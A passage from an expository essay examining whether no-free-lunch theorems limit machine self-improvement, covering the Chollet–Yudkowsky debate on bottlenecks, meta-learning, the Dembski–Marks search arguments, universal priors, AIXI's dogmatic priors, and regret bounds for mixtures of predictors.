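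Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure this ability by how quickly the system learns new skills, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. A machine that repeatedly changed itself to learn new skills faster would fit both their proposal and the definition of general self-improvement. Their paper therefore gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible, although it gives reasons to expect one to consist of specialized parts.

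### Surroundings and bottlenecks

Chollet's claims about a mind's environment are more relevant to self-improvement than his use of the theorem. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if the rest of the line stays the same. Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its environment but replied that this doesn't show it needs a lot. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

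Go is a favourable case for self-improvement because a computer can simulate the whole game perfectly and quickly. Testing whether a drug works requires waiting for cells or patients to respond. The success of AlphaGo Zero therefore cannot rule out a sharp distinction between Go and broader problems such as scientific reasoning, though Yudkowsky saw none.

The two also disagreed over bottlenecks. Chollet held that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers. If b is the share of the work that stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the overall gain is

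1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

With s = 1,000, Yudkowsky's factor of 50 means that b is about 2%. If b were 20%, the gain would be about 5, and if b were 50%, progress would less than double, however fast the researchers thought. Chollet and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the value of b, which one could in principle measure, and no theorem about averages over all problems bears on it.

Bottlenecks also limit how fast a system improves, but they don't make improvement impossible. Chollet's examples of self-improving systems include robots that manufacture better robots and investors who reinvest their gains, and he wrote that "recursive intelligence expansion is already happening" at the level of civilization. But he denied that such processes accelerate for long, because he thought their growth tends to be linear or to level off. Yudkowsky countered that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially,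 though he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear and blamed this on human institutions. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), Boaz Barak accepted Chollet's point that individual intelligence rarely explains great influence. He disagreed about science, which he thought was accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next. For example, quantum physics helps people build computers, which in turn help physicists.

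The bottleneck argument still has defenders, who no longer need the theorem. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but that friction in the process will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

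There is now some direct evidence about the pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. One year at one company, with people still directing the work, is too little evidence to show whether the acceleration will last. But if the estimate is even roughly right, AI assistance has already sped up AI development, and the bottlenecks that Chollet described have not yet cancelled the gain.

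## Whether the theorem returns when a system learns how to learn

In Yudkowsky's coin example, a person supplied the better prediction rules. A self-improving system would have to find such rules itself, and a defender of the argument can reply that finding them is another learning problem, so the theorem applies again. This version is harder to dismiss because the defender accepts that the world has structure and that general ability need not mean an average over every conceivable problem, but still asks how a system could find out which structure its world has. Ebtekar and colleagues trace the usual answer back through time, with a learner's bias coming partly from a lifetime of experience, and the ability to learn from a lifetime coming from billions of years of evolution. Each of these steps is also learning, so each needs its own bias.

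### Keeping the method that tests best

Cross-validation is a common way to choose between learning methods. A program splits its training data into, say, ten parts, trains each method on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. It then picks the method with the fewest errors and trains it on all the data. Wolpert compares the scientist in his earlier example, who works this way, with a colleague who has the same favourite algorithms but uses anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the most errors. Each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the two have the same average off-training-set error over all problems.

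The eater who disliked six of the eight kinds of oatmeal can use cross-validation or anti-cross-validation to choose between two methods. The first predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and the second predicts the rarer one. The eater leaves out each of the six bowls in turn and predicts its label from the other five. The first method gets all six right, and the second gets all six wrong. Cross-validation therefore picks the first method, which predicts that G and H are both bad, and anti-cross-validation picks the second, which predicts that both are tasty. As before, each prediction has an average error of 1/2 over the four possible labellings of G and H. Giraud-Carrier (2008) explains the tie with an example of the same size in *Metalearning*, a set of tutorial slides. The six known labels are the same under all four labellings, so cross-validation picks the same method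 every time.

Cross-validation was reputed to be an exception to the rule that no method suits every prior, until *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) gave numerical examples in which the rule held for it too. Wolpert still finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the opposite procedure. He infers that scientists share a bias towards some prior over problems, which nobody disputes but which is very difficult to write down. He also leaves open a possible defence of cross-validation. Even if the two procedures perform equally well on average, there may be problems on which cross-validation wins by a certain margin and none on which it loses by as much, though nobody has yet turned this into a justification for using it.

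A more modest defence uses the earlier bound for empirical risk minimization. Suppose ten methods have each produced a prediction rule, and a program tests the rules on 10,000 fresh cases from the same distribution as the future cases. On average, the error rate of the rule that makes the fewest errors in the test is then within √(ln 10 / 20,000), or about 1 percentage point, of the lowest error rate among the ten. This guarantee is relative to the candidates, so if all ten rules are poor, the chosen one will be poor too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's justification for learning with a model is limited in the same way.

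Ebtekar and colleagues show that passing tests doesn't help a program predict new cases when nothing favours good candidates. Suppose a program has to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. It generates functions at random and keeps the first that gives the right answer on three test inputs. This takes about 19<sup>3</sup> = 6,859 attempts, and the function it keeps still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right on the next new input. A self-improving program that made random changes to its own code and kept those that passed its tests would be in the same position, unless the way it generated changes favoured some functions over others.

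### Learning from past problems

Cross-validation uses data from the problem at hand, while meta-learning also uses earlier problems. In Wolpert's example of meta-learning, Professors Smith and Jones each design a search algorithm for every objective function in a series, and an observer records whose algorithm does better. One could forecast the next contest by backing whoever has won more often, or by backing the other professor. Suppose Smith has won the first nine of ten contests. Two complete records fit these results, since either professor could win the tenth. If every complete record counts equally, Smith's past success doesn't help predict the tenth result. Wolpert points out that this is true even if Jones always searches at random.

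Counting every record equally is an additional assumption that does not follow from counting every objective function equally. Suppose Smith always uses search order B from Radcliffe and Surry's example, and Jones always uses order A. Over the eight functions, B is faster on three and A on two. If each contest uses a randomly chosen function, Smith wins about 60% of the contests that are not ties. An observer who doesn't know the professors' methods will do better in the long run by backing the past winner. The proportions are the same on a dial with a thousand positions, where functions almost never repeat, if the two orders agree after the third query. Smith is no faster on average, but the past record helps predict who will win, even under a uniform prior over objective functions. Wolpert is right that the observer needs some assumption about the world, though it can be weaker than the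 example suggests.

Ebtekar and colleagues state the general result as a corollary of the counting theorem for labels. Take N prediction problems, each with n possible inputs and k possible labels, and suppose a learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m. They prove that every possible solution to the next problem fits this experience equally well:

1. There are k<sup>n</sup> possible solutions to each problem. Give each solution a number.
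2. A series of N problems then amounts to one large labelling, in which the cases are the positions in the series and the labels are the numbered solutions.
3. By the counting theorem with N cases and k<sup>n</sup> labels, (k<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N−m</sup> series fit what the learner has seen.
4. Each solution to the next problem occurs in (k<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N−m−1</sup> of them, which is a share of 1/k<sup>n</sup>.

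For example, suppose a traveller with a three-position radio has visited three towns out of four, and only position 3 was clear in each. Eight series of four towns fit this experience, one for each combination of clear and unclear positions in the last town. Each position is clear in the last town in four of the eight series, so the traveller has learned nothing about which position to try first there.

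The corollary requires more than a uniform prior for each problem. Suppose every town has the same function, and all eight functions are equally likely to be the shared one. In the first town the prior is uniform, so all search methods tie. In the second, a traveller who remembers the first finds a clear signal at once whenever there is one. Weighting every series equally makes the problems independent, so nothing a system learns in one town can help it in the next. To apply the theorem to learning across problems, a defender therefore has to assume both that each problem lacks structure and that the problems are unrelated.

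### Evolution from a uniform start

Ebtekar and colleagues chose evolution as a test case because it seems implausible that microbes billions of years ago "knew" much. Their simplified model has an infinite population of creatures and no mutations. Each creature's genes fix one function, which maps each of the 19 numbers to one of the 19. Each day, one number is the test, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three tests are 4, 8 and 11, so every creature alive after day three passes all of them. On day four, the test is a new number.

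If the first population contained every possible function in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 of the survivors pass the new test, the same share as on day one. Three days of selection removed the creatures that failed on 4, 8 and 11 but did not favour any answer on the other 16 numbers. This is equivalent to a statistician updating a uniform prior. The survivors would all pass a second test on 4, but through memory rather than generalization.

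Ebtekar and colleagues do not think life began this way. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, and may have done so before life began. If so, functions that small circuits can compute, such as returning a number unchanged, would have been more common than others from the start. Physics and chemistry would have supplied the first bias, without any earlier learning.

### The search for a search

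A related argument measures how hard it is to find a better method. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) express the difficulty of a search in bits, where each bit halves the probability of success. If a blind guess succeeds with probability p and an assisted search with probability q, the assistance provides log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) bits of what they call active information. On a grid of 16 squares with one target, a blind guess has a 1/16 chance of success, and raising this to 1/2 takes 3 bits.

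They argue that finding a search this good is at least as hard as the search it is meant to help. Their model represents a search by the probability it gives to each square. If every such search is equally likely, the average chance of hitting the target is still 1/16. At most one search in eight can then have a chance of 1/2 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Picking one of these blindly therefore costs at least 3 bits, as much as it saves. Their newer theorem gives a far higher price. With K squares and one target, the share of searches that succeed with probability q or more is

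(1 − q)<sup>K−1</sup>

For 16 squares and q = 1/2, this is 1 in 32,768, so a saving of 3 bits costs 15.

The argument comes from the dispute over intelligent design (ID), the claim that living things show signs of a designing intelligence. If every good search needs information from outside, a supporter of ID can ask where evolution got its information. Dembski was a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, a leading promoter of ID, and Marks was an engineer at Baylor University. Dembski (2006) gave an early version of the argument in a draft, *The Conservation of Information*. In 2009 he announced a companion paper as a "Pro-ID Article".

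Dembski and Marks's mathematics is sound, but it assumes that all searches are equally likely, that all ways of searching for a search are equally likely, and so on at each higher level. They justify this with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which gives events equal probabilities when nothing is known about them. This is the same uniform prior as before, with the same weaknesses. Their result also measures how improbable it is to find a good search by blind choice, not how much time or computation an informed designer would need.

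They also claim that an arbitrary assumption about the target makes a search worse than blind guessing on average, but in their own example the search does equally well. The searcher chooses with equal probability between the right-hand column and the bottom three rows of the grid, then guesses a random square there. The chance of success is 1/6 if the target is in the lower right corner, 1/24 if it is in the lower left, and zero for three squares in the top row. The average over all 16 squares is 1/16. Dembski and Marks reach a negative result because they average the logarithm of the success ratio, and a single square with no chance of success makes that average minus infinity. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) proves more generally that any plan for making K different guesses among N squares finds a single target with average probability K/N. The essay goes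 too far in concluding that their theorem must be false. The inequality about logarithms is correct, but it is a mistake to read it as a statement about success rates.

The same essay objects that the model cannot represent a search guided by feedback. A searcher who gets honest answers to four yes/no questions that each halve the remaining squares can find the target wherever it is. No fixed set of probabilities for the squares can do that. Evolution also uses feedback, since organisms that fit their surroundings leave more offspring. The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) accepts the later theorems from Dembski's group but disputes what follows from them. The post describes a simple model in which reproducing organisms with different fitnesses find better genotypes far more effectively than random guessing, and it questions whether such a set-up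 needs a designer.

Self-improvement depends less on where information comes from than on whether a system can reuse it. Suppose the target stays on the same square for a thousand days. A searcher who does not know the square needs 8.5 guesses on average on the first day and one on each later day, about 1,008 in all. Searching from scratch every day takes about 8,500. Reusing the information works only because the problems are related, which Dembski and Marks's uniform measure excludes. Even a reader who accepted the whole argument could expect a self-improving program to start with the information its designers put into it.

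### A free lunch one level up

A hyper-heuristic is a program that searches for a good search method, scoring each candidate method by its performance on some test problems. Poli and Graff (2009), in *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists*, prove that in some practical situations hyper-heuristics are not all equally good, so the theorem does not always carry over to this higher level. McDermott (2019) explains why in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*. A hyper-heuristic can use only a few test problems, and these cannot produce every possible arrangement of scores over the methods. The set of higher-level objective functions is therefore not closed under permutation.

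The three-position radio shows this on a small scale. Each of the twelve two-query rules can be a candidate that scores 1 if it finds a clear signal on the test problem and 0 if it doesn't. When exactly one position is clear, eight of the twelve rules succeed. Relabelling the rules in every possible way would give 495 different lists of scores, but only three of those lists come from an actual problem.

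The difference affects results even under a uniform prior. Suppose a hyper-heuristic first tries a rule that queries position 1 and, if it finds noise there, queries position 2. If this rule fails, both positions are noise, so a rule that queries 2 and then 1 must fail too. A hyper-heuristic that next tries "1, then 3" finds a successful rule on seven of the eight problems, while one that next tries "2, then 1" finds one on only six.

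The advantage comes from not repeating queries, as in ordinary search, and applies only to the problem used for testing. On a new problem drawn from the uniform prior, the rule the hyper-heuristic chose succeeds with probability 6/8, like every other rule. *Free lunches for function and program induction* (Poli, Graff and McPhee, 2009) makes a similar claim about programs that search for functions or other programs, and explains it as meaning that these methods are not all equally good under every measure of performance. These results show that the theorem does not automatically hold at every level, but they do not show that a system can learn from nothing how to handle new problems.

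### Meta-learning with one assumption

In a set of slides, Giraud-Carrier asks, "Is Metalearning doomed?" and answers by comparing ways to find a method whose predictions match the distribution of problems in the world. A designer can build one by hand, but must then assume that the problems likely to occur are exactly the ones the designer cares about. Meta-learning instead estimates the distribution from problems that have already occurred. It needs records of those problems and must assume that experience is a guide to new cases. Giraud-Carrier calls this the fundamental assumption of science and says people also make it when they step onto a bridge.

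Foster Provost, who co-wrote the 2005 defence of meta-learning with Giraud-Carrier, made a similar case in a workshop talk that the blog post *Do you believe in induction?* summarizes. Success on the last hundred problems does not prove anything about the next one, but past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow either, and almost everyone expects it to.

The defence is reasonable, but Giraud-Carrier applies it unevenly. Giraud-Carrier rejects cross-validation in the slides because the theorem covers it, but the corollary shows that the theorem covers meta-learning too. If we may assume that experience is a guide to new cases, that assumption supports both methods. Meta-learning's advantage is that it has more evidence, since past problems can contain information that the current training set lacks.

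Because Hume's problem applies to any general assumption of this kind, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to rely on local assumptions that users make for each application. This approach suits an engineer with a particular task better than a system that has to choose its own models for unfamiliar tasks.

Such a system can still get a guarantee from the fairly weak assumption that its past and future problems are independent draws from one source. Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, gives a general way to prove error bounds for learners that use other tasks from the same environment. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, use a similar set-up to ask when recommending algorithms can, in some sense, "defeat" the theorem. For example, a system might score ten methods from 0 to 1 on each of 1,000 past problems and keep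 the method with the best average. The bound used for cross-validation applies, with problems in place of test cases. On future problems, the chosen method's expected score is within √(ln 10 / 2,000), or 3.4 percentage points, of the best of the ten.

This guarantee holds for any source of problems. If the source is uniform, all ten methods have the same expected score, so the guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If the source favours some pattern that one of the ten can exploit, the system will tend to find that method without knowing the pattern in advance. Wolpert's point is that structure must be known before it can justify a method, but that knowledge can come from experience, as long as the source of problems stays the same.

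In practice, past problems are scarce. Giraud-Carrier notes that few real-world classification tasks have accessible records. With 50 tasks instead of 1,000, the bound grows to 15 percentage points. Working out which algorithm suits the next task is hard, but a broad set of algorithms is easier to get. In experiments on tasks with three yes/no features, seven of 26 algorithms covered as many tasks as all 26 did, and on all but nine tasks, at least one algorithm beat chance.

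### How far a starting bias can take a system

The regress does prove that a system giving every series of problems equal weight cannot learn its first useful bias from data, however many levels of learning it has. But one starting bias can serve every level, because a learner, a program that improves it and a program that improves the improver together make up a single rule.

That bias can be small in absolute terms. Suppose the first population of creatures is uniform, except that one in a million returns every number unchanged. The table shows the share that survives each day if every test uses a new number.

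| Day | Uniform population | With one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 73% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 98% |

A starting share of one in a million is still far larger than the share in the uniform population, which is about one in 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each tenfold cut in the starting share delays the takeover by about 0.8 days. At the uniform population's share, the delay reaches 19 days. By then every number has come up, so there is nothing left to generalize to.

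The bias also doesn't have to single out the right answer. Suppose the first population consists of a million different functions chosen at random, in equal numbers, and the tests reward one of them. The survival rates are roughly those in the right-hand column, whichever function the tests reward. The starting population determines which functions the creatures can learn quickly, and they learn the rewarded one through experience. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, that the information about the data already built into a rival limits how far it can outpredict an ideal learner.

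Existing search methods also start from a non-uniform prior. McDermott argues that general-purpose methods are specialized to the problems people care about, because researchers designed them for those problems and kept the variants that worked. English made the same point about tools: "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems." A program that starts from such methods inherits their information about the problems they were designed for.

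A starting bias can still permanently limit what a system can learn. If no creature in the first population computes the rewarded function, and there are no mutations, the population can never learn it. A designer can avoid this by giving at least a little weight to every program the machine could run, but learning is slower when the right program starts with very little weight.

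## Universal priors and guarantees relative to available methods

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to everything a computer can print, and more to what short programs print. Under this universal prior, some learners do better on average than others. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat this as proof that general learning is possible in a world with any kind of structure. But the prior is an assumption about which problems are likely. Other results need no such assumption, because they compare a learner only with other available methods.

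### A prior made of random programs

The construction needs a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer when given an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's instructions.

1. Choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>.
2. Run the program and look at the string of 0s and 1s that it prints.
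3. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x.

As a formula,

M(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum runs over all programs that print x, with or without more bits after it, and counts each program only as far as the computer has to read before it has printed x. To predict what comes after x, a learner compares M(x0) with M(x1), the probabilities of x followed by a 0 and by a 1.

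*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of a million 1s, which takes three words to describe, with the record of a million coin tosses, which usually takes about a million bits. If a 100-bit program prints the million 1s, the universal prior gives that string a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. It gives the record of tosses roughly 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, which is the probability the uniform prior gives either string.

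Strings with short descriptions are rare, as Jansen's count of Java programs illustrates. Together they get almost no probability under the uniform prior but a great deal under the universal prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter describe the assumption as "some structure", which slightly understates it, because the universal prior also determines how much weight each kind of structure gets. If one pattern takes 50 more bits to describe than another, it starts with about 2<sup>−50</sup> of the other's weight.

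### The advantage in learning

Lattimore and Hutter first prove that a free lunch exists. If a fixed number of cases are left out of the training set and the total number of cases is large enough, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 on the missing cases. When every label in the training set is 1, this learner predicts 1 for the rest. A program of fixed length can label everything 1, but a labelling with an exception usually needs extra bits to specify where the exception is. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". The learner has already seen nearly every case, and its error may be only slightly below 1/2.

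Their main theorem is stronger. It concerns a learner that considers every labelling consistent with the training data and picks the one with the highest universal probability. Let K(f) be the complexity of the true labelling f, meaning the logarithm (base 2) of 1 over its universal probability. If the training set is a small random share θ of n cases, and the inputs are easy to describe, the learner's error on the other cases is at most about

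2K(f) / (θn)

For a labelling of a million cases with a complexity of 250 bits, 10,000 examples give a bound of 5%. This leaves out the constants in the full formula, which Lattimore and Hutter expect to be between about 100 and 500. Two constants of 250 would double the bound to 10%. For a random labelling of a million cases, K(f) is about a million, so the bound is far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

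This bound holds for each labelling separately, without averaging over a prior. The learner does well on simple labellings even in a world where they are rare, though it would then seldom encounter one.

The training examples also have to be spread out across the inputs. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that begin with 0, the simplest labelling that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If it instead sees inputs picked by coin toss, it will very likely find the right rule, at least in larger versions of the example, where the choice of computer matters less.

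### The advantage in search

Everitt and colleagues prove that optimization has a free lunch under the universal prior whenever there are enough candidates. Some functions score 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. A program of fixed length can describe the function with its 1 at the first candidate, but at least one of the others needs about log<sub>2</sub>|X| bits. These two functions have the same histogram but different probabilities, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie fails.

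The same functions limit the size of the advantage. They are called needle-in-a-haystack functions, and each has a description of at most about log<sub>2</sub>|X| bits plus a constant. There are |X| such functions, each with a universal probability of at least c/|X| for some constant c, so together they have a probability of at least c however large X is. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, every method needs (|X| + 1)/2 queries on average to find a randomly placed needle. Its expected number of queries under the universal prior is therefore at least

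c × (|X| + 1) / 2

This grows in proportion to the number of candidates, as it does for random search. The bound applies even to methods that no computer could carry out.

The bound's practical force depends on c. With a billion candidates, finding the top score would take at least 500,000 queries on average if c were 1/1,000, but the formula would give a minimum of far less than one query if c were 2<sup>−100</sup>. Everitt and colleagues mention a constant of about 2<sup>−100</sup> for a related bound, which applies to any computable method with a 100-bit description. The proof of that related bound uses a short program that simulates the method on every function and prints one on which it does as badly as possible. They consider these limits mainly of theoretical importance, but conclude that simplicity alone does not make a function easy to optimize. As in the "almost no free lunch" theorem,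 success in these bounds means finding the highest score.

### Another prior, and another computer

Wolpert, citing Lattimore and Hutter as an example, objects that such work "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior" and is therefore consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Both points are correct, and Lattimore and Hutter describe simplicity as a bias, though one that favours no particular style of structured problem. Everitt and colleagues defend the prior by supposing that some unknown program generated the objective function, which makes treating programs evenly seem more natural than treating functions evenly. But this is again the principle of insufficient reason, which Dembski and Marks applied to searches, and ignorance alone gives no reason to spread probability evenly over programs rather than over functions or searches.

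The universal prior also depends on the choice of universal computer, but the effect on prediction is limited. Replacing one computer with another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter. The number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence therefore also changes by at most a constant, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). That constant can be large. If every program on the chosen computer is longer than a thousand bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than a thousand mistakes.

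For an agent that acts, Leike and Hutter found no such limit. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They showed that a "dogmatic" prior can make it obey almost any rule:

1. Pick a computable rule of behaviour, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Add a world that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent follows the rule, but pays nothing for ever after the first breach. Give this world ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture.
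3. The agent expects at most 1/11 from breaking the rule, because the added world then pays nothing. It obeys as long as obedience promises more.
4. While the agent obeys, the added world and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations. The agent never collects any evidence against the added world.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the rule predicts every third bit correctly. The agent earns 1/3 on average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The trap works only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, since an agent that considers only the next reward predicts well.

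This result undermines Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which weights environments by a universal prior. Each choice of computer defines its own scale, and the AIXI built on that computer gets the top score. But an AIXI built on a different computer can score close to the minimum on the same scale, and any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some scale. Unequal weights therefore let the measure rank agents, but the ranking depends on the choice of computer.

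Leike and Hutter consider these computers unnatural, but there is no accepted test for a natural one. One possible test is whether the computer can imitate an ordinary machine with a short interpreter, but by their bounds, a dogmatic computer of the kind described above needs only 4 extra bits to do so. More exploration would help an agent escape a bad prior, but the exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

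### A bound that holds on every sequence

Some guarantees need no prior over problems. The simplest concerns predictors that assign a probability to each next bit. If a predictor assigns probability p to the bit that occurs, its loss is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. A predictor that always assigns 1/2 has a loss of exactly one bit per prediction, and one that assigns probability 1 to the correct bit has no loss.

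A mixture combines several predictors ν<sub>1</sub>, ν<sub>2</sub>, … with weights w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, … that add up to at most 1. The proof of its guarantee takes four steps:

1. Multiplying a predictor's probabilities for the successive bits of x gives ν(x), the probability it assigns to the whole sequence. Its total loss is log<sub>2</sub>(1/ν(x)).
2. The mixture assigns the sequence the probability ξ(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub>(x).
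3. No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub>(x).
4. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture − loss of ν<sub>i</sub> ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/w<sub>i</sub>)

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret against ν<sub>i</sub>. If ν<sub>i</sub> has weight 1/1024, the regret is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1024) = 10 bits. This bound applies to the total regret over a sequence of any length, even one chosen by an adversary.

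Suppose one predictor has weight 1/1024 and predicts every bit correctly with certainty, and the remaining weight is on a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each bit value. The first predictor gains weight relative to the second with every bit.

| Bits seen | Weight of the perfect predictor | Total loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 4.96 bits |
| 10 | 50% | 9.00 bits |
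| 15 | 97% | 9.96 bits |
| 20 | 99.9% | 10.00 bits |

After 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss is 10 bits and the coin-toss predictor's is 1,000, a difference of 990 bits. On any other sequence, the mixture's loss may be higher than the coin-toss predictor's, but by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1024/1023), or about 0.0014 bits.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because tiny losses on all the other sequences offset the large gain, as with the earlier predictor that kept a list of a million sequences.

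A self-improving predictor could use the bound to limit the harm from bad candidates. Suppose that, instead of replacing its current version, it mixes that version half and half with each new candidate. After ten rounds, the original still has weight 1/1024, so the system can be at most 10 bits behind it, however bad the candidates are. Whether the system predicts better than the original depends on the candidates.

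The bound does not apply to the number of mistakes. If a predictor must commit to 0 or 1, an adversary can always choose the other bit and make every guess wrong. On the resulting sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues call this an important limitation because many real decisions require committing to one action.

### What a better predictor would have to know

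The universal prior can also serve as a mixture of all programs. The mixture bound then limits its regret against any rival to roughly the length of the rival's description. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper bound, their Theorem 3, in which only information about the data counts:

L(M<sup>q</sup>, x) − L(μ<sub>p</sub>, x) ≤ MI<sup>q</sup>(p : x) + constant

L is the total loss on the data x, and μ<sub>p</sub> is a rival predictor with code p. M<sup>q</sup> is the universal predictor with access to background information q, which could be everything on the internet. The constant depends only on the reference computer. The quantity MI<sup>q</sup>(p : x) is the amount of information that p adds about x:

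MI<sup>q</sup>(p : x) = log<sub>2</sub> (M<sup>p,q</sup>(x) / M<sup>q</sup>(x))

The bound compares the probability that the universal predictor assigns to the data when it has both p and q with the probability it assigns when it has only q. A rival can beat the idealized learner by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code adds to what is already available.

A program that contains the results of the next 1,000 coin tosses can beat the ideal by about 1,000 bits, because its code adds 1,000 bits of information about them. A billion random bits unrelated to the tosses would give a program no advantage. Their length would increase the mixture bound but not the bound in Theorem 3.

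Giving the learner background information q also makes the choice of computer less important for prediction. If another programming language would suit the data better and its interpreter is in q, the learner needs only a short pointer to it. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this to a person who has memorized *Hamlet* and needs only the title to recall the text. But this does not let AIXI overcome a dogmatic prior, because the theorem is about predicting a given sequence, not choosing actions that affect what an agent observes.

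### Rewriting without new information

A rival might try to get ahead by designing a better predictor. In their Theorem 5, Ebtekar and colleagues consider a program r that uses the background information and random bits to generate the code p of a new predictor. They prove that, on average,

MI<sup>q</sup>(p : x) ≤ ℓ(r) + constant

where ℓ(r) is again the length in bits. So a small program cannot be expected to create much information about data it has not seen. A lucky random guess could still produce some, but the proof also implies that the chance of exceeding the bound by 20 bits is less than one in a million.

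Another part of the theorem bears more directly on self-improvement. On average, p contains at most a constant amount more information about x than r does. Let r be the original code of a system that rewrites itself without making new observations, and let p be its final version. The original code, the background information and the random bits together determine p, regardless of the number of rewrites. The final version therefore contains almost no more information about future data than the original, even if every line of code has changed.

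This limits only how far a system can get ahead of the ideal learner, so a system that starts well behind can still improve greatly. Suppose the data are the binary digits of π. A predictor that sees no pattern in them has a loss of one bit per digit. If it rewrites itself to calculate π, its loss falls to zero. This improvement creates no information, since a short program for π was possible from the start. A system can also add to its background information by making observations, and the theorem does not limit what it may find.

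The gap below the ideal is large because no computer can run the ideal learner. Computing M(x) exactly would require determining which programs eventually print x and which run forever without doing so, and no general procedure can decide this. A computer can only approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and giving less time to longer ones. Ebtekar and colleagues estimate that this approach can match a short, fast rival, but with a slowdown that grows exponentially with the rival's length. For a 100-bit rival, it would be slower by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

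No computable predictor can have the same guarantee. For every computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it does unboundedly worse than another predictor that takes about the same time. This second predictor makes the opposite prediction with high confidence. One could combine the two in a mixture, but another predictor would outperform that mixture in the same way.

The theory ignores computing time, so it treats some real discoveries as if they took no work. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They see preliminary evidence that modern neural networks share some of the ideal's preference for simple functions. But a system with limited time has to search for good programs, and Theorem 3 does not cover how long that takes.

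### Schurz and Wolpert

Ebtekar and colleagues took the idea of competing only with accessible methods from Gerhard Schurz, the philosopher who criticized the uniform prior because using it amounts to assuming in advance that the world is irregular. Schurz advocates meta-induction, which tracks how well each accessible method has predicted so far and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the more successful methods.

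Copying the method with the best record so far would not be enough. Suppose two forecasters always disagree about whether it will rain, so that exactly one is right each day. If the one who is ahead is always wrong the next day, someone who copies the leader can be wrong every day, although each forecaster is right about half the time. A suitable weighted average of the forecasts avoids this problem. In the long run, Schurz's method does as well as the best method accessible to it, whatever the world is like.

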